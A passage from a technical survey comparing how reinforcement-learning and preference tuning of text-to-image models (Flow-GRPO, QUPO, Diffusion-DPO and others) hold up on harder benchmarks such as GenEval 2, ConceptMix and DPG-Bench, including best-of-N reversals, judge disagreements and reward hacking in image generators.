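| Measure | GenEval, 63% → 95% | GenEval 2, 18.0% → 23.5% |
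|---|---|---|
| Points | 32 | 5.5 |
| Relative increase | 51% | 30% |
| Share of errors removed | 86% | 7% |

The gain is smaller on GenEval 2 by all three measures. The relative increase is the most informative, because under the p^k rule a uniform improvement produces a larger relative increase on prompts with more requirements. The relative increase was instead smaller, so much of the improvement per requirement did not carry over to GenEval 2.

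Tuning that has no connection to GenEval can raise a model's GenEval 2 score almost as much as tuning on GenEval does. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev for diversity, with rewards for correct counts and for a preference score, and the model's GenEval 2 score rose from 24.6% to 27.6%.

How much DiffusionNFT and AWM improve on the base model depends on whether the base model uses guidance, a sampling setting that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each step. Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard use a guidance value of 4.5, while DiffusionNFT and AWM use 1.0, which switches guidance off. Without guidance, the base model scores 23% on GenEval and 10.0% on GenEval 2, while DiffusionNFT scores 95% and 18.3%. When the base model uses guidance, DiffusionNFT still scores 32 points higher on GenEval but almost the same on GenEval 2, where the base model scores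 18.0%. DiffusionNFT does need less computation, since guidance requires the model to run twice at each step.

### ConceptMix

Wang and Ying also used a second hard test, *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which differs from GenEval in wording as well as content. Each prompt combines a random object with one to seven further concepts from eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relationships. GPT-4o then writes a natural description that includes them all, so the prompts have no fixed template. It also rejects contradictory combinations, such as a triangular person, but allows unusual ones such as a horse made of glass.

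There are 300 prompts for each number of added concepts, 2,100 in all, each with two to eight requirements. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o answers one yes-or-no question per concept, and a picture gets full marks only if every answer is yes. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters on 81% of pictures, and individual raters agreed with each other on 85%.

All eight models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2024 did worse as prompts included more concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored close to zero with three added concepts, and even the best model, DALL·E 3, struggled with five. The researchers also examined 1,000 captions from LAION, a dataset used to train many image models. Captions that mentioned an object covered an average of 2.75 of the eight concept categories, and none covered more than six. Image models may therefore have trained on few complicated descriptions even before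 tuning.

Wang and Ying used Soft-TIFA instead of GPT-4o to score images on ConceptMix. With one image per prompt, Flow-GRPO raised the base model's score from 41.1% to 45.5%. This 4.4-point gain is a relative increase of 11% and a 7% reduction in errors. The base model scores much higher on ConceptMix than on GenEval 2, but the gain in points is no larger.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, such as best-of-32, a model generates N images for a prompt and a scoring model picks the best. If each image has an independent chance q of being correct and the scorer is reliable, the chance that the selected image is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^N. A large N helps most on prompts where q is small but not zero.

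A tuned model can therefore be better with one image and worse with many. Here is an invented example with one easy prompt and one hard prompt.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per image, easy prompt | 40% | 70% |
| Success rate per image, hard prompt | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average score with 1 image | 21% | 35% |
| Average score with 128 images | 96% | 74% |

With 128 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the easy prompt, so the tuned model's advantage there disappears. The remaining difference is on the hard prompt, which the base model solves 92% of the time and the tuned model 47%.

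Wang and Ying found a milder version of this on GenEval 2. They drew 128 images per prompt from each model and calculated the expected best score for smaller N by averaging over all subsets of N images. The table gives the GenEval 2 scores in per cent for different N. QUPO is their own method, described below.

| Model | Guidance | GenEval | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
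| Base model | 4.5 | 63 | 18.0 | 41.9 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Flow-GRPO, released | 4.5 | 95 | 23.5 | 44.1 | 56.6 | 66.6 |
| Flow-GRPO, retrained | 4.5 | 91 | 21.9 | 41.4 | 54.1 | 64.7 |
| GRPO-Guard, retrained | 4.5 | 95 | 24.0 | 42.8 | 54.5 | 64.4 |
| QUPO | 4.5 | 88 | 22.9 | 46.2 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| Base model | off | 23 | 10.0 | 32.2 | 48.1 | 60.6 |
| DiffusionNFT | off | 95 | 18.3 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 56.1 |
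| AWM | off | 90 | 20.4 | 38.3 | 49.1 | 58.1 |

The released Flow-GRPO model outscores its base model with up to 16 images per prompt but scores lower with 32 or more. At 128 images, the base model scores 68.5% and Flow-GRPO 66.6%. With the same guidance setting, GRPO-Guard, DiffusionNFT and AWM also finish below the base model, by 2.5 to 4.5 points. On ConceptMix, Flow-GRPO loses its lead sooner. It is slightly behind with 8 images, and with 128 it scores 82.3% against the base model's 85.4%.

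These differences are small, and the tuned model is still the better choice for someone who generates a single image. Keeping the best of four images from the base model gives 33.7% on GenEval 2, compared with 23.5% for a single image from Flow-GRPO. The results imply that the base model could already draw many of the pictures that tuning made more common, and that some of the correct pictures it drew only rarely became even rarer after tuning.

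The gains also depended on the number of requirements in the prompt. On GenEval 2 prompts with three or four requirements, all four methods clearly beat the base model with one image, but most of the advantage disappeared as the number of images grew. On prompts with nine or ten requirements, their one-image scores were close to the base model's, and with 128 images all four methods scored below it.

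In these tests, Soft-TIFA both picked the best of a model's 128 images and scored it, so a model could benefit if Soft-TIFA overrated one of them. Wang and Ying therefore repeated the comparison, using Qwen3.5-9B to pick the image and InternVL3.5-8B to score it. The base model still overtook Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, and it also did so when InternVL3.5-8B both picked and scored the image. No people rated the images, so a weakness that these automated judges share could still affect the result.

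### The quantile argument

Wang and Ying express the reversal in terms of how tuning changes a model's worst, typical and best images. Rank all the images that a model might draw for a prompt from worst to best, and let u be an image's rank as a fraction, so that u = 0.5 is the median. Let ΔQ(u) be the tuned model's score at rank u minus the base model's score at the same rank, averaged over prompts. The tuned model's advantage with N images is then

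A(N) = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) × N u^(N−1) du

Drawing N images amounts to drawing N ranks at random, and the best image is the one with the highest rank. All N ranks fall below u with probability u^N, so the highest rank has density N u^(N−1), the derivative of u^N. Averaging ΔQ(u) over this density gives the formula.

With one image (N = 1), every rank counts equally. With 128 images, the top 5% of ranks account for 99.9% of the weight, and the top 1% account for 72%. A model that improves its typical images but not its best ones will therefore score higher at N = 1 but not at N = 128.

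The formula is true of any two models, so it can't explain why tuning affects the best images. That effect is an empirical finding from GenEval 2, where the tuned models scored higher than the base model over most ranks but lower at the very top.

One plausible cause is that tuning makes a model's images more alike. Wang and Ying measured the average perceptual distance (LPIPS) between two images for the same prompt, and found that it fell from 0.70 for the base model to 0.58 for Flow-GRPO. Less variety means fewer unusual images, including unusually good ones. But the loss of variety can't be the whole cause, because QUPO's images are also less varied than the base model's, at 0.65, and QUPO still scores higher than the base model at 128 images.

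Too much training doesn't seem to be the cause either. Wang and Ying tested earlier versions of Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, saved when each had reached 88% on GenEval. With four images per prompt, both were already behind the base model. At 128 images, they scored 63.2% and 59.9%, lower than the later versions in the table.

### QUPO

Flow-GRPO draws images in groups, but it rewards each image for its own score. Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO) rewards an image for what it adds to the best score in a group. Its objective is a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k scores for k from 1 to T:

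J = Σ k^α × B(k)

B(k) is the expected best score among k images, and α controls the weight on large k. Wang and Ying used T = 16 and α = −0.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With T = 1, the objective is the average score of a single image.

For each k, QUPO credits an image with the average best score of the subsets of k images that include it, minus the average best score of those that don't. Suppose k is 2 and the model draws four images, only one of which is correct. Every pair with the correct image has a best score of 1 and every pair without it has a best score of 0, so the correct image gets a credit of +1. Each wrong image gets −1/3. If three of the four images are correct, every pair contains a correct one and all four credits are zero. The k = 2 term therefore gives no training signal on prompts that the model mostly gets right, and a strong one on prompts where correct images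 are rare.

QUPO scores 70.0% on GenEval 2 with 128 images, 1.5 points above the base model. It also has the highest score in the table at 8 and 32 images. But on GenEval it scores 88%, the lowest of the tuned models. A developer who chose a method by its GenEval score would reject QUPO, even though it does best on harder prompts when several attempts are allowed.

A control experiment links this result to the objective. When Wang and Ying lowered T from 8 to 1 and kept the rest of the training the same, the model's score with 128 images fell from 69.7% to 67.3%, again below the base model.

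QUPO does more to preserve the base model's ability than to add to it. On ConceptMix with 128 images, QUPO scored 85.6% and the base model 85.4%. The pattern was similar for Bagel, which has a different architecture. UniGRPO, a GRPO method for models of this kind, raised Bagel's GenEval score from 74% to 85%, but lowered its GenEval 2 score with 64 images from 71.7% to 68.9%. QUPO raised the GenEval score to 83% and left the GenEval 2 score almost unchanged at 71.8%.

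### Text rendering and preference scores

Gains from reinforcement learning don't always reverse. Wang and Ying also tested models tuned with Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT or GRPO-Guard to write legible text in pictures. The reward came from a program that reads the text and counts how many characters would need to change to match the request. The harder test used 800 prompts from TextInVision, a benchmark for text in images. The requested text averages about six words, roughly twice the length in training, and includes rare words, invented words and punctuation. The tuned models stayed ahead of the base model at every N up to 128. Their lead shrank as N grew, at least partly because they were approaching the maximum score while the base model could still catch up.

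The gains held up best for preference scores. The models were trained with PickScore as the reward, then tested on different prompts with a different preference model, HPSv2. The tuned models' lead was about as large with 128 images as with one. However, the new prompts were not chosen to contain more requirements, and PickScore and HPSv2 are both trained to predict which images people like. This test is therefore less demanding for the tuned models than the move from GenEval to GenEval 2.

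### Why the gain shrank

GenEval 2 differs from GenEval in its judge, vocabulary, wording and number of requirements. Any of these differences could have reduced the gain, and the results by requirement count help separate their effects.

The change of judge can't be the whole explanation. If Flow-GRPO had only learned to score well on the GenEval detector, its Soft-TIFA scores would not have improved at any requirement count, but they rose clearly at three and four requirements. Soft-TIFA also uses one question per requirement regardless of prompt length, so the change of judge doesn't obviously explain why the gain fades on longer prompts. The change may still account for part of the overall drop, since some of the original 32 points probably came from making pictures easier for the detector to analyze.

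New vocabulary is harder to rule out. Half of GenEval 2's objects are outside COCO, and its materials, patterns, verbs and counts above four are also new to a model tuned on GenEval. Short and long prompts draw on the same vocabulary, so the gains at three and four requirements show that unfamiliar words don't cancel the benefit. But long prompts contain more of them. Three different objects chosen at random all come from COCO only about one time in eight. If each unfamiliar word weakens the gain, the gain would fade as prompts got longer. Separately scoring the prompts that use only GenEval's vocabulary would test this without new images.

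Familiar wording clearly contributes to the gain on GenEval itself. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the GenEval prompts without changing their meaning, and compared the scores before and after.

| Model | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 58% | 63% |
| Flow-GRPO | 92% | 81% |
| DiffusionNFT | 88% | 77% |

Rewriting the prompts without changing the requested objects, colours or counts helped the untuned model and hurt both tuned ones. Flow-GRPO's lead over the untuned model fell from 34 points to 18, so about half of its advantage depended on GenEval's exact style of prompt. Familiar wording could also explain why the gain on GenEval 2 fades as prompts include more requirements, because that benchmark's short prompts look more like GenEval's than its long ones do. "Two metal toys" is close to a GenEval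 prompt without "a photo of", but no GenEval prompt resembles the one with flamingos, a sheep and croissants.

A wider range of training prompts may reduce this problem. *Lens* (2026) tuned the same base model in separate 180-step runs, on 8,406 prompts from many categories and on subsets of them. It reports that the narrower sets limited generalization.

The remaining possible explanation is a floor effect, in which the base model is so weak on GenEval 2 that even a full improvement per requirement would barely raise the score. Under the p^k rule, the rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval corresponds to a rise in the success rate per requirement from about 82% to 98%, or 15 points. People judged that Stable Diffusion 3 medium, a close relative of the base model, met 64.5% of requirements on GenEval 2. Adding 15 points to that rate would raise its predicted whole-prompt score by about 17 points.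 A floor effect could therefore explain about 15 points of the drop in gain from 32 points on GenEval to 5.5 on GenEval 2, or somewhat more than half. This estimate is rough because it borrows a figure from another model and compares whole-prompt scores with geometric means.

A model with a low starting score can also make a large measured gain. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen-Image-2.1 for GenEval 2 itself, using written critiques of the model's own pictures, and its geometric mean rose from 13.3% to 40.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen-Image-2.1 was probably capable of more than its initial score suggested. Qwen-Image-2512, which the paper describes as the weaker model, scored 32.6% before any tuning.

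With one image per prompt, the tuned models improved clearly on prompts with few requirements and hardly at all on prompts with many, much as they would under a floor effect. With 128 images per prompt, all four tuned models scored below the base model on prompts with nine or ten requirements. A floor effect can't explain these losses, because it can only hide improvements.

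## Image models tuned on human preferences and scored by preference models

A GenEval reward depends only on what a picture contains. Many developers instead tune image models on people's choices between two pictures, and people choose partly for colour, lighting and style. The developers then usually test the tuned model with a preference model, which predicts the same kind of choice. A model that produces more attractive pictures after tuning will do well on such a test even if it follows prompts no better than before.

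### How Diffusion-DPO works

Much of this work starts from Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues (2024) adapted from DPO. DPO needs each output's probability under both the model in training and the reference model. A language model can compute these probabilities, but a diffusion model, which builds a picture from noise in small steps, can't do so in practice. Diffusion-DPO uses errors in removing noise instead. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*:

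1. Take a prompt, the picture people preferred and the picture they rejected.
2. Add random noise to both pictures, at a randomly chosen level.
3. Have the model in training and the reference model each predict the added noise.
4. For each picture, compute s, the squared error of the model in training minus the squared error of the reference model.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the loss −log σ(−β × [s(preferred) − s(rejected)]), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) and β plays the same role as in DPO.

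Suppose s is −0.02 for the preferred picture and +0.01 for the rejected one, and β is 50. The term inside σ is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model gives an 82% probability to the choice people made, and training increases that probability.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of s, so it can fall because the model gets better at the preferred picture or worse at the rejected one.

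### The three usual prompt sets

Tests of Diffusion-DPO and its successors mostly use prompts from Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and PartiPrompts. *FestDPO* (September 2026) still used all three, with 500 prompts from each.

The Pick-a-Pic dataset (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) was collected through a web app. Users wrote a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture, and users chose again. The second version of the dataset has 851,293 picture pairs for 58,960 prompts. The test set has 500 prompts, each from a different user, so a few frequent users can't dominate it. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) notes that the users' prompts lean towards artistic content.

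Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected the 798,090 choices in HPDv2 from paid annotators for *Human Preference Score v2*. About a quarter of the dataset's training prompts are captions of COCO photographs. The rest are user prompts from the DiffusionDB database that ChatGPT rewrote as clear sentences. Many of the originals were lists of style words, with 15% naming the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% including "artstation", the name of an art website.

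PartiPrompts has 1,632 prompts written to test a wide range of abilities, but no recorded choices. Each prompt has one label for its subject category and another for the aspect that makes it hard to draw.

None of the three sets fixes the number of requirements per prompt, and their prompts vary a lot. "A panda riding a motorcycle", from Pick-a-Pic, has five words and three requirements (panda, motorcycle, riding). Another Pick-a-Pic prompt has 26 words. The first twelve describe a classic car with a transparent shell and visible internal parts, and the other fourteen specify fine detail, high resolution, volumetric lighting and a particular camera. A preference model can respond to those fourteen words, but a GenEval-style judge could not check most of them.

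Rewriting made some HPDv2 prompts easier. One original asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, in the manner of two named artists, and also as a hyperrealist work. The rewritten version, "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis", has about two requirements. But HPDv2 also has a 23-word prompt about two cats, one grey and one black, in steampunk clothes in front of a ship, which has about nine requirements, as many as a long GenEval 2 prompt. The usual tests include some hard prompts, but each set gets only one average score, so a reader can't tell how a model did on the hard ones.

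### Preference models and win rates

PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on 583,747 Pick-a-Pic choices. It encodes the prompt and the picture as vectors and uses their dot product to compute a score. The predicted probability that a user prefers picture A to picture B is σ(score of A − score of B). HPSv2 is also a version of CLIP, trained on HPDv2. ImageReward, a third preference model, is built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model.

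PickScore predicts people's choices well, with 70.5% accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set, where ties earn partial credit. People who had not written the prompts reached 68.0%, and random guessing 56.8%. When PickScore selected the best of several pictures, human raters preferred its selection to the image model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selected more attractive pictures than the original CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. HPSv2 also combines attractiveness and faithfulness, because Wu and colleagues' annotators ranked pictures by overall preference, which could reflect both.

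Researchers usually have the tuned and untuned models generate images from the same prompts, score both with a preference model, and report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the tuned model scores higher. Every win counts the same, regardless of the margin. In one comparison discussed below, tuning raised the average PickScore from 20.68 to 21.43, and the tuned model's win rate was 81%. For two images with exactly those scores, PickScore predicts that 68% of people would choose the higher-scoring one.

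A win rate also compares two models without measuring how well either one follows the prompt. If a prompt asks for seven flamingos, and the untuned model draws four while the tuned model draws five in better light, the tuned model can win even though both counts are wrong.

### Preference gains on other prompts

The size of a preference gain depends on the prompts, even when the judge stays the same. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), Diffusion-DPO raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) by 0.45 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and by 0.26 on PartiPrompts. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports gains of 0.53 and 0.37 on the same scale. The gains may be smaller on PartiPrompts because the tuning data came from Pick-a-Pic and part of the improvement is specific to that style of prompt, or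 because PartiPrompts is harder.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from simple to complex prompts more directly in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*. Their method, TailorPO, generates two half-finished pictures from the same starting point, estimates which will turn out better, and applies DPO to the pair. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 simple prompts about animals, then tested it on 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. This table gives the gains over the untuned model.

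| Score | Gain on simple animal prompts | Gain on 500 complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| HPSv2 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| PickScore | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Almost all of the HPSv2 gain and about a quarter of the ImageReward gain carried over. All four gains stayed positive, so the model learned more from tuning on animals than how to draw better animals. The PickScore gain is tiny in both cases, since a difference of 0.11 corresponds to a predicted preference of 53% to 47%.

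These results don't show that the tuned model met more requirements. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, and the other three scores combine looks with content. The "complex" prompts are complex compared with the animal prompts, since the panda on the motorcycle is one of them. Wang and Ying's finding that preference gains persist with 128 images per prompt has the same limitation, because a preference model scored those images too.

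### When PickScore and CLIP disagree

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (May 2026) compared several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original model. They used three preference models, an aesthetic score and the original CLIP, which was not trained on people's preferences. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | PickScore, Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic | CLIP, Pick-a-Pic | CLIP, PartiPrompts |
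|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 77.4 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| SePPO | 82.7 | 84.5 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 50.4 |
| SPIN | 81.3 | 77.4 | 69.9 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| Diff.-NPO | 81.6 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 60.3 | 54.7 |

SPIN is a self-play method that trains a model to favour the pictures in a dataset over pictures from its own earlier version. It won 81.3% of comparisons with the original model under PickScore but only 44.7% under CLIP. PickScore must therefore have scored SPIN's picture higher while CLIP scored the original model's higher in at least 36% of the comparisons. On PartiPrompts, SPIN won 72.7% under PickScore and 39.0% under CLIP. Even with each of the 1,632 prompts counted only once, a 39.0% win rate is about nine standard errors below 50%.

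SPIN and Diff.-NPO do equally well on PickScore, but their CLIP results differ by almost 16 points on each prompt set. Diff.-NPO, Hu and colleagues' own method, had an advantage in this comparison because they ranked its pictures during tuning by the average of five scores, including CLIP, and then tested it with the same five. Online DPO, a version of Diffusion-DPO that generates new pictures as it trains, had the same advantage. The SPIN and SePPO models were earlier public releases.

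Including CLIP in the reward did not always prevent the split between preference and CLIP results. When Hu and colleagues tuned SDXL in the same way, Diff.-NPO won 82.7% of PartiPrompts comparisons under PickScore but only 45.8% under CLIP. Its average CLIP score still rose slightly, from 35.23 to 35.34, because its wins were larger on average than its losses.

The standard version of Diffusion-DPO seems to do better. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, it raised SDXL's preference scores and also its CLIP score, from 36.36 to 37.53 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and from 35.72 to 36.61 on PartiPrompts. Whether preference scores and CLIP score disagree therefore depends on the tuning method, and a PickScore win rate doesn't show whether they do.

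However, CLIP is a rough measure of instruction following, because it gives one score for the whole prompt, including style words, and doesn't check each requirement separately. SPIN's results show that preference and one measure of text match can move in opposite directions, but not that SPIN draws fewer of the requested objects.

### PickScore and requirements on strong models

In *CAST* (September 2026), which also proposes a training method, Yu and Lu scored 307,772 images from four strong open models (Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage) with both PickScore and the GenEval 2 judge. Unlike PickScore, the GenEval 2 judge checks requirements separately.

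| Measure, range over the four models | PickScore | GenEval 2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.887–0.907 | 0.734–0.829 |
| Standard deviation ÷ average | 0.045–0.048 | 0.177–0.225 |

They then paired images made for the same prompt and checked whether the two judges ranked each pair in the same order. The judges agreed on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ignoring ties, that is a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.05 to 0.13.

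Yu and Lu conclude from the first result that PickScore is saturated on strong models, so it provides little signal for reinforcement learning. The narrow range is weak evidence for this. A perfect picture has no fixed PickScore, so how close a model is to the ceiling depends on the scale used. On the original scale, where averages are a little above 20, a 4.5% relative spread is about one point, more than SPIN gained from tuning. GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a narrow range matters only if the remaining differences are mostly noise.

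The pairwise result doesn't depend on scale, and it is more damaging. Of two images made from the same prompt, the one PickScore rates higher is the one that better meets the requirements only slightly more often than chance. Near-ties may explain some of this weak agreement, because strong models often meet nearly every requirement in both images, and small errors in either judge then decide the order. Counting only pairs in which one image clearly met more requirements would show how much. The result also covers only how PickScore ranks images from finished models, so it can't show whether tuning on preferences makes a model better or worse at following prompts.

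Human preferences are also harder to predict when pictures are of similar quality. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. PickScore was also trained on pictures made by models from 2023 or earlier, so it may have drifted as GenEval's detector did. *HPSv3* (2025) addresses that problem by adding photographs and pictures from newer models such as FLUX.1-dev to HPDv2, but it kept the HPDv2 prompts without making them harder.

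### Diffusion-DPO on dense prompts

Karthik and colleagues tested several preference-tuned versions of SDXL on DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts. They measured how well the images matched the prompts with VQAScore, which uses a single question per prompt, and DSG, which splits each prompt into separate questions and so is close to a per-requirement score. They measured visual quality with Q-Align.

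| Version of SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Diffusion-DPO, Pick-a-Pic choices | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| MaPO | 74.53 | 84.54 | 0.80 |
| SPO | 74.73 | 84.71 | 0.82 |
| DPO, new pictures, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, new pictures, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

Diffusion-DPO gained 2.1 points on DSG, removing about 8% of the errors. This improvement is modest next to the win rates measured with preference models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Online DPO won 78% of PartiPrompts comparisons against SDXL when scored by PickScore. The two figures come from different versions of DPO, so the comparison is only rough.

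MaPO, which drops the reference model, and SPO, which compares images at each denoising step, clearly improved visual quality but barely changed how well the images matched their prompts. Comparing models by PickScore can easily hide this weakness. In *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024), SPO had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 21.87 to 21.40 on HPDv2 prompts and 21.85 to 21.63 on PartiPrompts. On DPG-Bench, with SDXL as the base model, SPO gained 0.1 points on DSG, while Diffusion-DPO gained 2.1.

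Karthik and colleagues built their own dataset by generating new pictures for the Pick-a-Pic prompts with four models, including SDXL and the stronger Stable Diffusion 3 medium. In a control, choosing the "preferred" picture at random still raised DSG by 1.0 point, compared with 3.4 points when HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, chose it. About 30% of the DSG gain therefore needed no preference information. On VQAScore, random labels gained only 0.1 of the 1.9 points, so nearly all of that gain depended on the preference labels.

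RankDPO, which trains on a ranking of several pictures instead of one pair, had the best text match. It also raised SDXL's GenEval score from 55% to 61%. Scores rose 12 points on two objects and 7 on counting, but fell from 15% to 14% on position. One of the five models that ranked its training pictures was VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so RankDPO is not purely preference tuning. Its result shows that DPO can improve instruction following when the labels take account of it.

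### The same PickScore, different GenEval scores

*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, by Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (November 2026), provides the best evidence that preference gains can carry over to content. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore or HPSv2.1 with five methods, all of which use the reward's gradient (the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise its score). They tested the models on 200 GenEval prompts, with 16 images per prompt and three training runs per method. The untuned model scored 63.3%.

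| Method | GenEval after tuning on PickScore | GenEval after tuning on HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| VGG-Flow | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| RSM | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| SERF | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| Adjoint Matching | 70.8% | 60.8% |

None of these models had trained on GenEval's detector, so their training did not reward exploiting its errors, as Flow-GRPO's might have. Adjoint Matching with PickScore raised the score in five of the six categories, including by 11 points on counting and 12 on colour attribution. The sixth, single objects, was already above 99%.

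Passaro and colleagues chose versions of the five PickScore-tuned models with nearly equal rewards. Their average PickScores on Pick-a-Pic prompts were between 23.3 and 23.5, up from 21.5 before tuning. Judged by PickScore alone, the five models would have looked equally successful, but their GenEval scores ranged from 7 points below the untuned model to 7 points above it. DRaFT-LV's score for colour attribution fell from 52% to 33%.

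CLIP would not have been a reliable guide either. Across both rewards, five methods and two prompt sets per reward, the CLIP score fell in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untuned model. SERF tuned on HPSv2.1 scored slightly lower than the untuned model on CLIP for both prompt sets, but 4 points higher on GenEval. So SPIN's GenEval score could have stayed the same or improved despite its poor CLIP results.

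The largest gain on this easy test was 7.4 points, compared with 32 for tuning on GenEval itself. As with Flow-GRPO, some of the gain could come from pictures that are easier for the detector to recognize. Passaro and colleagues did not test the models on GenEval 2. They also chose reward levels at which the pictures showed no pronounced reward hacking, so the results apply to moderate tuning.

### Reward hacking

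Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a higher reward while getting worse at what the reward was supposed to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a small image model, on several rewards and tracked other scores during training. When they used HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but two measures of how well the pictures matched their prompts fell. One came from the object detector Grounding DINO, and the other from a model trained to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise consistently. The pictures became oversaturated, with vivid backgrounds and less accurate objects, and after about 1,200 steps the scores began to collapse.

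The same model improved on WISE, another benchmark for image models. Tuning on HPS raised its score for consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296, and tuning instead on Grounding DINO, a reward meant to improve content, raised it to 0.291. The effect of preference tuning on text match depended on the prompts and the judge, even for a single model and reward.

Models tuned on content rewards, from either the detector or the text-match judge, had the opposite problem. They improved on their own reward, but their preference and aesthetic scores fell and they drew simpler scenes. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains but did not remove the oversaturation.

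All of these rewards also often missed malformed objects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, with only one picture in each pair having a visible defect, such as a bent tennis racket or a duplicated limb. HPS gave the picture without the defect a higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than chance. ImageReward was right 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still detects a bent racket as a racket.

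## Prompt length compared with number of requirements

Karthik and colleagues tested preference-tuned models on DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 67 words. Image models tend to make more mistakes on such prompts than on "a photo of two backpacks", but long prompts usually contain more requirements too. The extra words might make each requirement easier to miss, or there might just be more requirements to miss. Developers who want a harder test could pad easy prompts if length causes the failures, or add requirements while keeping prompts short if the number of requirements does.

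### DPG-Bench

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced DPG-Bench in *ELLA* because earlier benchmarks used short prompts. GPT-4 wrote its 1,065 prompts, mostly by adding detail to short prompts from older datasets, and people checked them. This table compares the average DPG-Bench prompt with one from PartiPrompts.

| Average per prompt | PartiPrompts | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 9.1 | 67.1 |
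| Nouns | 3.5 | 20.9 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 0.9 | 11.6 |
| Prepositions and conjunctions | 1.4 | 9.1 |

DPG-Bench prompts are about seven times as long, with six times as many nouns and twelve times as many adjectives and adverbs. Because length and content increase together, we can't tell from a low score which of them caused it.

GPT-4 also turned each prompt into a set of linked questions, which mPLUG answers for four pictures per prompt. Because the questions are linked, a picture without a hat also fails the question about the hat's colour. The final score is the average share of questions passed, which Karthik and colleagues reported as DSG. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 63.2% and DALL·E 3 scored 83.5%.

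DPG-Bench no longer separates models well. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on DPG-Bench and on GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with categories that combine requirements such as colour and count. Models scored on both tests ranged from 24.6% to 68.6% on GenEval++, but only from 81.6% to 86.0% on DPG-Bench. Partial credit narrows the range on DPG-Bench, and so might errors by mPLUG, which rejected most of the correct pictures in NegT2IBench. Still, prompts of 67 words are evidently not enough to make a test hard for current models.

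### TIIF-Bench

*TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests length more directly by including a short and a long version of each prompt. The benchmark has 5,000 prompts in all. GPT-4o wrote the long versions, with instructions to enrich the language without adding objects, entities or events. For example, the long version of "The birds are more numerous than the fish" adds dawn light on the birds' feathers and compares the fish to shadows under rippling water.

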